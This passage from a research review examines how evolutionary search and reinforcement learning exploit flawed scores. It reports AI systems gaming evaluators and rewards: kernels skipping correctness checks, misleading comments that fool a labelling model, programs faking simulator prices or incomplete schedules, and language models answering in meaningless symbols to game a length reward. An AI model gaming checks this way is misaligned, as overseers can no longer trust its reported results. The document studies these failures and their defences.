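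The circle problem allows both kinds of check. The evaluator can shrink every circle until none overlap or stick out, then add up the radii. The score still changes gradually as the circles move, and every score belongs to a valid arrangement.

### Missing responses, skipped checks and misleading comments

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They also used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt that generated disguised requests for testing the probes. In this second search, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced requests so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted the missing response as a success. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the evaluator to count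 it as a failure. GenProg had benefited from a similar mistake with missing files.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolved CUDA kernels, short programs that run on graphics processors, and claimed large gains in speed. After outsiders tested the kernels, the company published a correction saying that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code. In some cases, the flaw let a kernel avoid the check that its results were correct. A kernel that skips part of its calculation can be very fast, so speed is a meaningful score only if that check works. Sakana AI made the evaluation stricter and said it would revise its results.

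A language model used as an evaluator has a different weakness, because text can influence it. In ACES, a 2024 system that builds a varied collection of programming puzzles, one language model writes the puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle needs, much as MAP-Elites assigns a robot to a cell by its behaviour. Comments in some puzzles misled the labelling model, and Dharna and colleagues cite ACES as an example of language models manipulating a labelling system. A comment has no effect when a program runs, but it can change the label and so make the collection look more varied than it is. Deleting comments before labelling would prevent this, although misleading variable names might have a similar effect.

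### Simulators of computer systems

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) has the best counts of exploits in this kind of search. The researchers examined 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. Three tasks used evaluators that estimated how well a program would manage a computer system, and the other two were geometric. For each run, the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring program had done the task.

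| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check | Effect on evolution's advantage over independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | Largest ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast (sending data to many places) | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1 per cent |
| Cloudcast | A plan with a false price | 2 of 113 | One ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
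| PRISM (serving language models) | A server that answered 2 per cent of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because the comparison already excluded these programs |
| Circle packing and the Heilbronn problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 each | None |

The evaluator scored the transaction scheduler on throughput but did not check whether the schedule was complete. A schedule with only three transactions scored about 21,000, presumably because it finished very quickly, while the best complete schedules scored about 4,400.

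The false prices in Cloudcast were harder to find. The simulator calculated a plan's cost from network data that the program submitted with the plan, instead of from the original network. A plan could therefore deliver all the data and be priced at a fraction of its true cost. Running the program again gave the same false price, and only comparing the two networks revealed the error. Nick Cheney's soft robots had similarly been able to influence their simulator's time step.

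The two geometric tasks had no such failures because their evaluators checked the constructions directly. In the Heilbronn problem, for example, the program places points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The evaluator can check that every point lies inside the outer triangle and calculate the area of every triangle the points form.

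### How one inflated score spreads

An exploit spreads because the search chooses parents by their scores. With Ishibashi and colleagues' settings, Vesper keeps five separate populations, called islands, with at most five programs on each. It takes 70 per cent of parents from the top fifth of an island, which is a single program when the island is full. If that program is an exploit, 70 per cent of the new programs on the island start from its code. After every 50 programs, Vesper copies the highest scorers to the neighbouring islands, so the exploit can soon reach all five.

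The size of the false score hardly matters, because Vesper selects by rank. But an exploit can stay in first place permanently. The 26 circles cannot cover more area than the square, so π times the sum of their squared radii is at most 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is greatest when all the circles are equal, which gives

Σ rᵢ ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

A program with a false score of 3 will outrank every valid arrangement, however long the search continues. Without hack detection, Vesper's stronger model produced scores above ten billion.

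Exploits can also spread through the examples in a language model's prompt. In OpenEvolve, a public reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, the prompt contains the three highest-scoring programs and two chosen for variety. The model can copy an exploit from one of these programs into a program that descends from a different parent.

Oved and colleagues found that in their worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as that exploit. Those candidates used tokens that could have gone toward finding real schedules.

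### Checks before, during and after the search

Exact verification is the strongest defence, and the two geometric tasks show its effect. It is possible only if a computer can decide whether a result is correct. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* asks for either such a check or an expert who certifies the result. Georgiev and colleagues went further with one construction, using other AI systems to prove that it worked for a whole class of cases and to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They did not do this for most of their results, and some of the proofs were too difficult to formalise.

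In engineering, a check may establish that a design works but not that it is worth using. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a change to an arithmetic circuit that had to pass verification to confirm that it was correct. For a rule that assigns work to computers in Google's data centres, the company reports results from actual use, which a simulator score could not have established. The rule has been in production for over a year and has recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

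A user can also look for flaws in the evaluator before the search starts. Bäuerle and colleagues' interface runs the starting program in a test environment, and a language model then compares the set-up with a list of known reward hacks. The researchers write that this was effective at finding common hacks early, but new ones still often appeared during the search. They describe the evidence for their tools as limited, and they did not compare experiments with and without this check. A list of known hacks is also unlikely to include a new hack like the redefinition of length. The mathematicians started with short runs, looked at what the programs were doing, closed the loopholes and started again.

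Vesper checks every candidate during the search. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate agent reads it and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that fail this inspection cannot become parents. When the stronger of two models wrote the programs, the agent rejected 7.8 per cent of them in one set-up and 16.6 per cent in another. It rejected none of the weaker model's programs.

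Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more hacks, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The evidence is limited to one task and two runs per set-up. The inspecting agent also used the weaker model, so it might have missed hacks written by that model. However, the weaker model never produced an impossible score even when Vesper ran without inspection, which suggests that it did not find the crudest exploits.

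The model's access to files and tools may also matter. In Vesper, the language model works as an agent that can read files, run tests and correct its own code. OpenEvolve sends the same model a prompt and takes a single reply. The stronger model produced no impossible scores in OpenEvolve, although nothing screened its programs for hacks.

Inspection did not clearly improve the final result. Ishibashi and colleagues say that it helped the stronger model, but in their table the best valid score was 2.63599 with and without inspection in one set-up, and lower with inspection in the other. Inspection used part of a fixed budget, so the search tested about a quarter fewer programs. In the runs without inspection, the researchers discarded scores above 3 at the end. That rule works for this problem because such scores are impossible, but it would miss a hack that scored 2.64. An inspector that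 reads code could also be fooled by the kind of misleading comment that affected ACES.

Held-out metrics, which the search never optimises, can reveal when a score has improved through an exploit or luck. In Kramár and colleagues' main search, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs. A probe's measured error depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, and the researchers believe that a large early improvement came from selecting lucky runs. They reduced this effect by training each design several times. On separate test data, the final design had a weighted error of 2.53 per cent, compared with 3.53 per cent for the starting design, a smaller improvement than the search's own scores had suggested. They recommend starting with a small run and finding out why the held-out metrics lag behind the score before running a larger one.

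Oved and colleagues checked the programs after the search had finished. This corrected the reported scores but could not recover the computation already used. In three transaction-scheduling runs, programs using the exploit had filled the whole upper part of the stored population, so the researchers left those runs out. They suggest recording during the search how much of the task each candidate completes.

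### How much evolution adds to sampling

The same study examines whether evolution is needed. The alternative is to give a language model only the task description, request thousands of independent programs and keep the best. Researchers usually compare the two methods using equal numbers of programs. But an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs and grows during the run, so each evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), while each independent program used 4,000 to 6,000. A run of 200 evolved programs at 27,000 tokens each would use as many tokens as 1,080 independent programs at 5,000 each.

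When both methods used the same number of tokens and the exploits were removed, evolution with GPT-5 mini beat sampling by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. Evolution won by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues think that making many small improvements to a good program works well on this problem, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

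The paper attributes much of evolution's apparent advantage to unequal budgets, but in its own figures the exploits account for more of it. Equalizing tokens instead of the number of programs lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. Removing the false schedules lowered the largest single ratio from 5.06 to 1.02.

The result also depends on the language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again beat sampling clearly on the Heilbronn problem and narrowly on circle packing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was ahead by 30 per cent on average across the three tasks about computer systems, and by more than 50 per cent on Cloudcast. Evolution's scores were also still rising when the comparison ended, while those from sampling had almost levelled off. So evolution can improve results considerably on some tasks, but when one of these systems finds a clever solution or an exploit, that may be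 due in large part to the language model.

Independent sampling does not prevent exploits. If one program in 1,000 is an exploit, a sample of 8,000 has a 99.97 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a user who looks only at the scores will choose it. But no later programs are derived from it, so the user can delete it and keep the next best program.

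## Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning compared on language models

None of the game studies tested evolution and reinforcement learning with the same flawed reward and comparable training. Qiu and colleagues came closer when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, to give short answers. They adjusted all its weights using either an evolution strategy or a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. The model learned to answer with meaningless symbols in some GRPO runs but in none of the evolution-strategy runs.

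### A reward that measured only length

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then uses the model's gradient to make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. Like PPO, GRPO differentiates the model but not the reward, so neither GRPO nor evolution strategies had an analytic gradient of the reward in this comparison.

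The reward for an answer y was

R = −|len(y) − len(s)|

where s is a short correct answer and len counts characters. The intended goal was a correct answer in as few words as possible, but nothing in the formula checks correctness. If the question is 3 + 5, the answers "8", "9" and "%" all earn the maximum reward of 0.

Qiu and colleagues trained the models on only two prompts, this sum and a question about whether penguins can fly if all birds can. (The reference answer to the second was "No", although the premises imply "Yes", but only its length affected the reward.) They tested the trained models on eight other questions, such as what the capital of France is, and rescaled the rewards so that 1 means a perfect match in length and 0 means a difference of 2,000 characters.

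The exploit scores almost as high as the intended solution. The eight reference answers are one to five characters long, so a model that answered every question with a single symbol would be less than two characters off on average and would score 0.999, compared with 1 for a model that gave all eight reference answers.

Both methods produced 30 answers per prompt in each of 1,000 rounds, and Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times. They also measured the *KL divergence*, which indicates how far a trained model's answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving an answer and the original's, averaged over the trained model's answers. If a trained model always gives a one-token answer that the original gave one time in five, the divergence is ln 5, or about 1.6. If the original gave that answer one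 time in a thousand, the divergence is about 6.9.

GRPO can include a *KL penalty*, which lowers the objective by β times the divergence. In the example, the penalty would be 6.9β for the symbol and 1.6β for the ordinary answer. If both had the right length, any positive β would therefore favour the ordinary answer. But at β = 0.01 the difference is only about 0.05, which may be too small to affect the outcome of a noisy training run.

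The table gives the average test results, with the spread between runs after the ± sign. It omits settings with an average reward below 0.85.

| Method and setting | Reward | KL divergence | Runs that answered in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | some |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | some |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
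| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

The evolution strategy had no KL penalty and received no information about divergence from the original model. It still matched or beat GRPO's reward while staying closer to that model, and its results varied much less between runs.

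### What the averages leave out

Qiu and colleagues excluded the runs that had exploited the reward, so the first two rows of the table cover at most three runs each. The excluded runs had probably moved furthest from the original model, so leaving them out may explain why GRPO's divergence was lowest with no penalty, even though a stronger penalty should reduce divergence.

The GRPO runs that found the exploit may also have had the highest rewards. A reward of 0.919 corresponds to an average error of about 160 characters, whereas a single-symbol answer would be off by two. The evolution strategy's rewards peaked near 1, so most of its answers were probably off by much less than 160 characters, but some must have stayed long. The similar averages therefore do not show that the evolution strategy had raised the reward as far as those GRPO runs had.

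A slightly stronger penalty stopped the symbols and gave a reward close to the evolution strategy's best. It was the next value of β above 0.01 among the eleven that Qiu and colleagues tried. They note that the right value probably depends on the problem and may take a long search to find. Lowering the learning rate was not a good alternative, because GRPO's answers then stayed about as long as the original model's.

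Qiu and colleagues ran the evolution strategy only twelve times across three noise levels, and none of the runs produced symbols. A method that exploited the reward in 22 per cent of its runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no exploitation in twelve runs.

Qiu and colleagues counted only meaningless symbols as reward hacking. This definition excludes a model that answered "9" to 3 + 5, although that model would also have exploited the reward. The table has no column for correct answers, because they relied instead on the KL divergence, which correlates strongly with how well a model answers questions. The result covers one task, one model and one kind of exploit.

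### Why the evolution strategy may have avoided the symbols

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the two methods apply randomness in different places. GRPO explores by drawing each token at random, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that scores well. Suppose the original model answers with a lone symbol once in 10,000 attempts. If every round used both prompts, a GRPO run would sample 60,000 answers. About six would be lone symbols, each earning a high reward. The evolution strategy adds its noise to the weights, so it would need to find a weight change that makes the symbol likely.

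The second reason is that averaging the score over a cloud of nearby candidates lowers narrow peaks. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model exploiting the reward usually has few neighbours that score as well, so the search is unlikely to settle around it.

Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack direct evidence for their broader hypothesis, that noise in the weights smooths an uneven reward. One test would be to add noise to the weights of a GRPO model that answers in symbols and see whether the symbols disappear. A model that answers every question with the same symbol might keep doing so after a small change to its weights. The exploit would then not be a narrow peak, and an evolution strategy could settle on it.

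Elsewhere in the paper, Qiu and colleagues call evolution strategies "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than gradient-based methods, and suggest that models trained this way are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. Their slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning also list a lower tendency to reward hacking among the method's advantages. The conciseness experiment is weak support for such general claims, and it did not test guardrails.

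### Harder flawed rewards

A reward that GRPO exploits in every run would be a more informative test. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. The model already exploited it before GRPO training began, when 56 per cent of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. During training, the share of answers accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. All five runs followed this pattern, although each sampled only 320 answers. If an evolution strategy started from the same model and did not learn to exploit this checker, that would be much stronger evidence than twelve runs without exploitation on the length reward.

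The result might also depend on the reinforcement-learning method. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found hacking rates of 48 to 53 per cent for GRPO and 67 to 68 per cent for RLOO across three model sizes. The rate for a third method, DAPO, was about the same as RLOO's on the smallest model but slightly lower than GRPO's on the largest. The paper attributes GRPO's robustness to normalising rewards within each group, which dilutes extreme ones. Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy also normalises rewards across its population, so normalisation is unlikely to explain why it did better than GRPO.

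In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning discovered more known loopholes in simulated regulations than an evolutionary search that left the model's weights unchanged.

### Whether evolution strategies cause more forgetting

The low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment suggested that evolution strategies disturb a model less than GRPO does. Three studies from 2026 examined this on tasks that reward correct answers, and they provide evidence about side effects rather than exploits.

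In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Qiu and colleagues' implementation to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. At each stage they also tested the model on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. The evolution strategy had nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best, while the HellaSwag score under GRPO stayed stable.

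After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left around 95 per cent of the weights almost untouched, while the evolution strategy changed most of them. Abdi and colleagues blame the forgetting on these large, widespread changes, but acknowledge that they measured forgetting with a single test.

Abdi and colleagues also disagree with the original paper, by Qiu and colleagues, which reports a clear win for the evolution strategy on Countdown. They compared the methods on four tasks with two small models, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases. The gap was usually three or four percentage points, but on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B it was 22. They suggest that differences in the GRPO software, the settings or the evaluation may explain the disagreement.

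In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, both separately and in sequence, and switched off GRPO's KL penalty to make the comparison cleaner. With 300 updates per task, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on every task in separate training, but in sequential training it badly damaged what the model had learned earlier. With 100 updates per task, the model retained earlier skills much better.

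Even with 100 updates, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent over the sequence under the evolution strategy, while under GRPO it rose to 78.3. But on a test of following instructions, the model gained 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and lost 1.3 under GRPO.

Hoy and colleagues partly reproduced the low KL divergence. After training on Countdown alone, the divergence on Countdown questions was 0.21 for the evolution strategy and 0.38 for GRPO. After training on mathematics, however, the divergence on chemistry questions was 0.62 for the evolution strategy and only 0.01 for GRPO. Some of these figures varied widely between runs, but the evolution strategy generally caused more change outside the training task. Qiu and colleagues had measured the divergence on eight short questions much like the training prompts, so they could not have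 seen this kind of change.

### Random drift in the weights

Hoy and colleagues explain the large weight changes as a random walk. Most directions in which the weights can move have almost no effect on the reward, so in those directions the scores are unrelated to the noise. Each update then moves each weight by a random amount with variance α²/N, where α is again the learning rate and N the number of candidates. The variances add up over T updates and d weights, which gives an expected squared distance of

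α²Td/N

from the starting point. In their experiment, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and d was about 4 billion. After 100 updates the formula gives a distance of 86.6, and they measured 87.3. After 400 updates it gives 173.2, and they measured 173.0. Nearly all the movement was therefore what pure noise would produce, even though the model had learned four tasks.

Hoy and colleagues found that moving the weights along the evolution strategy's path affected unrelated tests much as moving them in a random direction did. Small movements did little harm, but large ones reduced the scores. This explains how a model can move so far without losing most of its abilities. The distance keeps growing after the task score has levelled off, so further updates add risk with little benefit. That fits the decline on HellaSwag, most of which came after Countdown had stopped improving. A larger population would reduce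 the drift, but halving the distance takes four times as many candidates per update.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, also found large weight changes, 41 to 44 times those of GRPO, but argue that such changes do not necessarily cause forgetting. Reversing the changes of 0.0015 or less, which made up 78 to 93 per cent of the changed weights, left performance on the training task broadly the same. They think Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its 200 training examples. Overfitting seems less likely to explain the fall in MMLU, because Hoy and colleagues saw no sign of it when they trained on each task separately with the same settings.

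Ba and colleagues' main evidence is that models trained on school mathematics kept their performance on five other tasks, but the strength of that evidence depends on the measure. The table gives the average change from the original model across those tasks, in percentage points, first for single-answer accuracy and then for the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct.

| Model | One answer, evolution strategy | One answer, GRPO | Best of 32, evolution strategy | Best of 32, GRPO |
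|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

GRPO did better than the evolution strategy on single answers with all three models, but the evolution strategy did better with 32 attempts. Ba and colleagues attribute the latter result to GRPO concentrating on fewer kinds of answer. Neither method caused a loss as large as those in the two earlier studies. This is good evidence that an evolution strategy need not cause severe forgetting, but these models were trained on only one set of problems, while Hoy and colleagues' model was trained on four tasks in a row. Ba and colleagues warn that evolution strategies may preserve abilities unevenly across tasks and repeated rounds of training. Qiu and colleagues' 2026 conference poster lists random walks in the weights and ways to overcome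 forgetting as subjects for further work.

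## What the missing gradient explains

People who blame exploits on the missing gradient may be thinking of several properties of evolutionary search. It can cross jumps in the score, it keeps the highest-scoring candidates, and it tries many variants of the same solution. These properties affect exploits differently, and gradient-based learners share some of them.

### Jumps that a derivative misses

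Suppose the score is again a step function, 1 wherever x is above 1 and 0 everywhere else, and a search starts at x = 0. The analytic gradient there is 0, so a search that follows it never moves. An evolution strategy instead generates candidates by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to x. About 16 per cent of them land above 1, so the average score is 0.159, and it rises at a rate of 0.242 as the centre moves right. With 100 candidates, the strategy would estimate this slope as 0.24, give or take 0.06, which is accurate enough to move the search towards the step.

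Many bugs take effect all at once. A file of correct answers either exists or has been deleted, and a braking force either fits in the number format that stores it or overflows. A search that relied only on the analytic gradient would usually miss such a bug, so the common claim is partly right.

But sampling finds only the cliffs its noise can reach. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, about one candidate in 32,000 lands above 1. If a bug requires five parameters to all exceed 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 triggers it about once in 10,000 attempts. Blind search therefore tends to find bugs that require few conditions to be met at once, or bugs where each step towards them raises the score slightly.

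Smoothing a simulator does not necessarily make its gradient more useful. Many simulators replace a jump, such as the one between sticking and sliding, with a steep ramp. If the score climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 1 and x = 1.001, the slope on the ramp is 1,000. Averaging exact derivatives over the same noisy candidates gives the correct result in the long run, but only about one candidate in 4,100 lands on the ramp. In a batch of 100, there is a 98 per cent chance that every derivative is zero, which leaves no scatter to reveal the error. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*.

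In one experiment, a ball hits a bar that turns on a pivot, and the aim is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. The best throws are close to ones that miss the bar altogether. The optimiser that used exact derivatives adjusted the throw until it missed and could not recover, while the one that used estimates from scores alone settled on a throw at a safe distance from missing. In a simulated tennis game with a 21-parameter controller, the learner that used exact derivatives still missed many of the balls after training, while the one that used scores learned to return them.

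Suh and colleagues' remedy is to mix the two estimates:

α · (average of exact derivatives) + (1 − α) · (estimate from scores)

The method chooses α to reduce the noise, but lowers it when the two estimates disagree too much, since disagreement suggests a nearby jump. On the tennis task, the mixture succeeded and converged slightly faster than using scores alone. Such a learner would also again be able to find bugs that lie across a jump.

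None of these tasks had a flawed score. They show that learners relying on exact derivatives can miss an improvement on the far side of a cliff and fail to avoid a drop, and the same should apply to an exploit on the far side. But PPO and most other reinforcement learning methods estimate their gradients from scores, as an evolution strategy does. The lack of simulator derivatives can therefore explain why both reinforcement learning and evolution strategies find bugs in games, but not why one would find more than the other.

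### Selection favours lucky errors

If 1,000 candidates are each scored by their true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the highest score will be about 4.58 on average. Half of that, 2.29, is true value and the rest is error, so the winner is usually a good candidate whose error also raised its score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the true value X and the error Z are independent and normal with mean 0, a candidate with score s has an expected true value of

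s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the errors have four times the variance of the true values, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 7.25, but its true value averages only 1.45.

Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to get less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

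The optimizer's curse weakens when one option is clearly better, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time but is still disappointed by 0.54 on average, not the 0.22 originally reported. When they are two standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.21.

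Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian corrections, which pull each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand. This can change the choice if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. A design that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 1, while one that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6, so the second is the better choice despite its lower score. The same problem arises in applied work, where analysts often use a model learned from data to estimate what a new decision policy would achieve. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that these estimates are too optimistic.

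When errors are normally distributed, trying more candidates increases both the winner's true value and the amount by which its score overstates that value. The best of a million candidates would score about 6.88 and have a true value of 3.44, compared with a true value of 2.29 for the best of 1,000.

That changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1. Half of these errors lie between 1 and 1.41, but one in 10,000 exceeds 100. The best of 1,000 candidates typically scores in the thirties or higher, but its true value averages less than 0.1. With a million candidates, that average falls below 0.01. The top candidate ranks first almost entirely because of a single enormous error, so selection is nearly random with respect to true value.

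*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that in many cases where a score has heavy-tailed errors, optimising it without limit gives results no better than not optimising at all. Software bugs can easily cause such errors. An integrator that doubles a creature's energy at every step, or a circle-packing program with a false score above ten billion, produces an error far larger than any real difference between candidates.

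Following a gradient can also accumulate errors, as selecting from a population does. Suppose the score depends on many parameters, and its slope along each one is the sum of a true slope and an error slope, both standard normal. A step along the exact gradient raises the score in proportion to the sum of (true + error)², which averages 2 per parameter. The true value rises correspondingly by the sum of true × (true + error), which averages 1, so half of the improvement is error. This is the same share as when a search keeps the best of 1,000 candidates. Policy-gradient methods also raise the probability of actions that happened to precede a high score. Engineers who save several versions of a network and keep the best one are selecting too.

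### Goodhart's law

These effects are instances of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues give as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that divides the ways this can happen into four:

- **Regressional.** The measure contains noise, and optimisation selects for the noise along with the value. The optimiser's curse belongs here.
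- **Extremal.** The measure works in the range where people checked it, and optimisation leaves that range. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which could be true up to a few paragraphs and false for ten pages.
- **Causal.** The measure relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. If informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer makes it longer but no more informative.
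- **Adversarial.** The system under training actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were not capable enough for this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that were.

If all the errors were regressional and met the assumptions of the formula above, the true value would always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues observed that it eventually fell, and they think extremal errors were mainly responsible. Punch's superimposed atoms and the false optima of surrogate models are also extremal errors. An optimiser only has to leave the tested range to encounter such errors, and it can do that with or without a gradient.

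### Noise that removes narrow exploits

The noise that lets an evolution strategy find cliffs can also make it miss an exploit. Suppose the score has a spike 100 points high and 0.01 wide, and the strategy samples with a standard deviation of 1. Even when the samples are centred on the spike, only about 0.4 per cent of candidates hit it, so it adds about 0.4 points to the average. A broad hill worth 5 points raises the average far more. A genetic algorithm that always keeps its best candidate needs to hit the spike only once to keep the full 100 points.

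This protection weakens as spikes get taller, because a spike's effect on the average depends on its height multiplied by its width. A spike of the same width worth a million points would add about 4,000 to the average. Averaging also fails against broad exploits. Karl Sims's falling creatures would have scored almost as well if they had been slightly taller or shorter, so averaging over neighbours would hardly have lowered their scores. The user also loses the protection by deploying the highest-scoring candidate from the whole run instead of the final centre.

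In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) demonstrated both effects on artificial landscapes with two parameters. They compared an evolution strategy with *finite differences*, which estimates a slope by changing each parameter very slightly. One landscape rose towards a high plateau but had several small peaks on the way. With σ = 0.16, the strategy passed over the small peaks and reached the plateau. With σ = 0.048, it jumped from peak to peak and got stuck on the last one. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the first peak, as finite differences did.

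On another landscape, a strip with a score of zero separated the start from a better region. Wide noise let the strategy cross the strip, because some candidates landed on the other side. When the researchers removed the better region, the strategy stayed where it was. Finite differences could cross the strip only with momentum, a common addition that keeps the search moving in its recent direction. But momentum also carried the search into the zero-score area when there was no better region beyond it.

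Wide noise can also prevent the search from reaching a good solution. The strategy stopped early on a path that narrowed as the score rose, because too many of its candidates fell off the sides. On a hill with a hole in its summit, it placed its centre in the hole, where the score was lowest, because most of the surrounding candidates scored well.

The researchers then tested a more realistic problem, making a simulated humanoid walk. They compared the evolution strategy with a genetic algorithm and with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO. All three trained the same network architecture, with about 167,000 weights, to a score of roughly 6,000. The researchers took ten networks from each method, made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each, and divided the median score of the copies by the score of the original.

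The evolution strategy's networks were significantly more robust than TRPO's. The genetic algorithm's were the most fragile, even when the researchers altered them only by the much smaller amounts the algorithm had used for mutation. Neither the evolution strategy nor the genetic algorithm had a gradient, so the missing gradient cannot explain the difference between them. A better explanation is that the evolution strategy optimised the average score of a cloud of networks, while the genetic algorithm ranked individual networks.

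Some genetic algorithms favour robust solutions, as evolution strategies do. Lehman and colleagues note that this happens if mutations are large and the algorithm does not automatically keep its best candidates, because a parent on a narrow peak then produces mostly poor offspring.

The humanoid experiment measured how well networks tolerated changes to their weights. Its score was not flawed, and nobody counted exploits. A network that exploits a simulator error could also tolerate such changes. The experiment does support one step in Qiu and colleagues' explanation of why their evolution strategy produced no meaningless symbols, because it shows that evolution strategies can favour broad solutions in large networks.

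The 2020 note *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* proves that the difference between the evolution-strategy and finite-difference estimates shrinks to zero as the population grows. This is compatible with the results of Lehman and colleagues, though it appears to contradict them, because the proof uses finite differences with perturbations as large as those of the evolution strategy, while Lehman and colleagues used very small ones. Finite differences with wide perturbations also blur the score, so both results imply that the width of the noise is what matters.

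### Smooth flaws and exact gradients

An analytic gradient can make exploitation faster if the flaw is smooth. Suppose a learned model has 10,000 inputs and an error that raises the score by 1 for each unit that any input moves in the right direction. Moving every input by 0.01 in its right direction raises the score by 100, and the gradient gives all 10,000 directions. If a search instead chooses the directions at random, a typical change alters the score by about 1, and the best of 1,000 such changes adds about 3.2. An evolution strategy that combines the scores of 100 candidates into a step of the same length adds about 10.

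The example resembles an *adversarial input*, an image or text with small changes that cause a neural network to misclassify it. Each change has little effect, but thousands of them add up, and attackers can calculate them from the network's gradient. The gradient makes such errors easier to find, but it isn't required. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) describes an experiment by Anh Nguyen and colleagues in which evolutionary search produced varied patterns that a deep network confidently misidentified.

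Engineers who optimise a design through a learned model face the same problem. The parabola x(x + 1)/2 from the surrogate-model example has a slope of x + ½, so an optimiser that follows the slope runs to the edge of the permitted range, just as an evolutionary algorithm would. With the gradient, the optimiser can take fewer steps to leave the region where the model is reliable, so there is less time to notice the problem. But the gradient also speeds up real improvement, so it does not by itself increase the share of the gain that is false.

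### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

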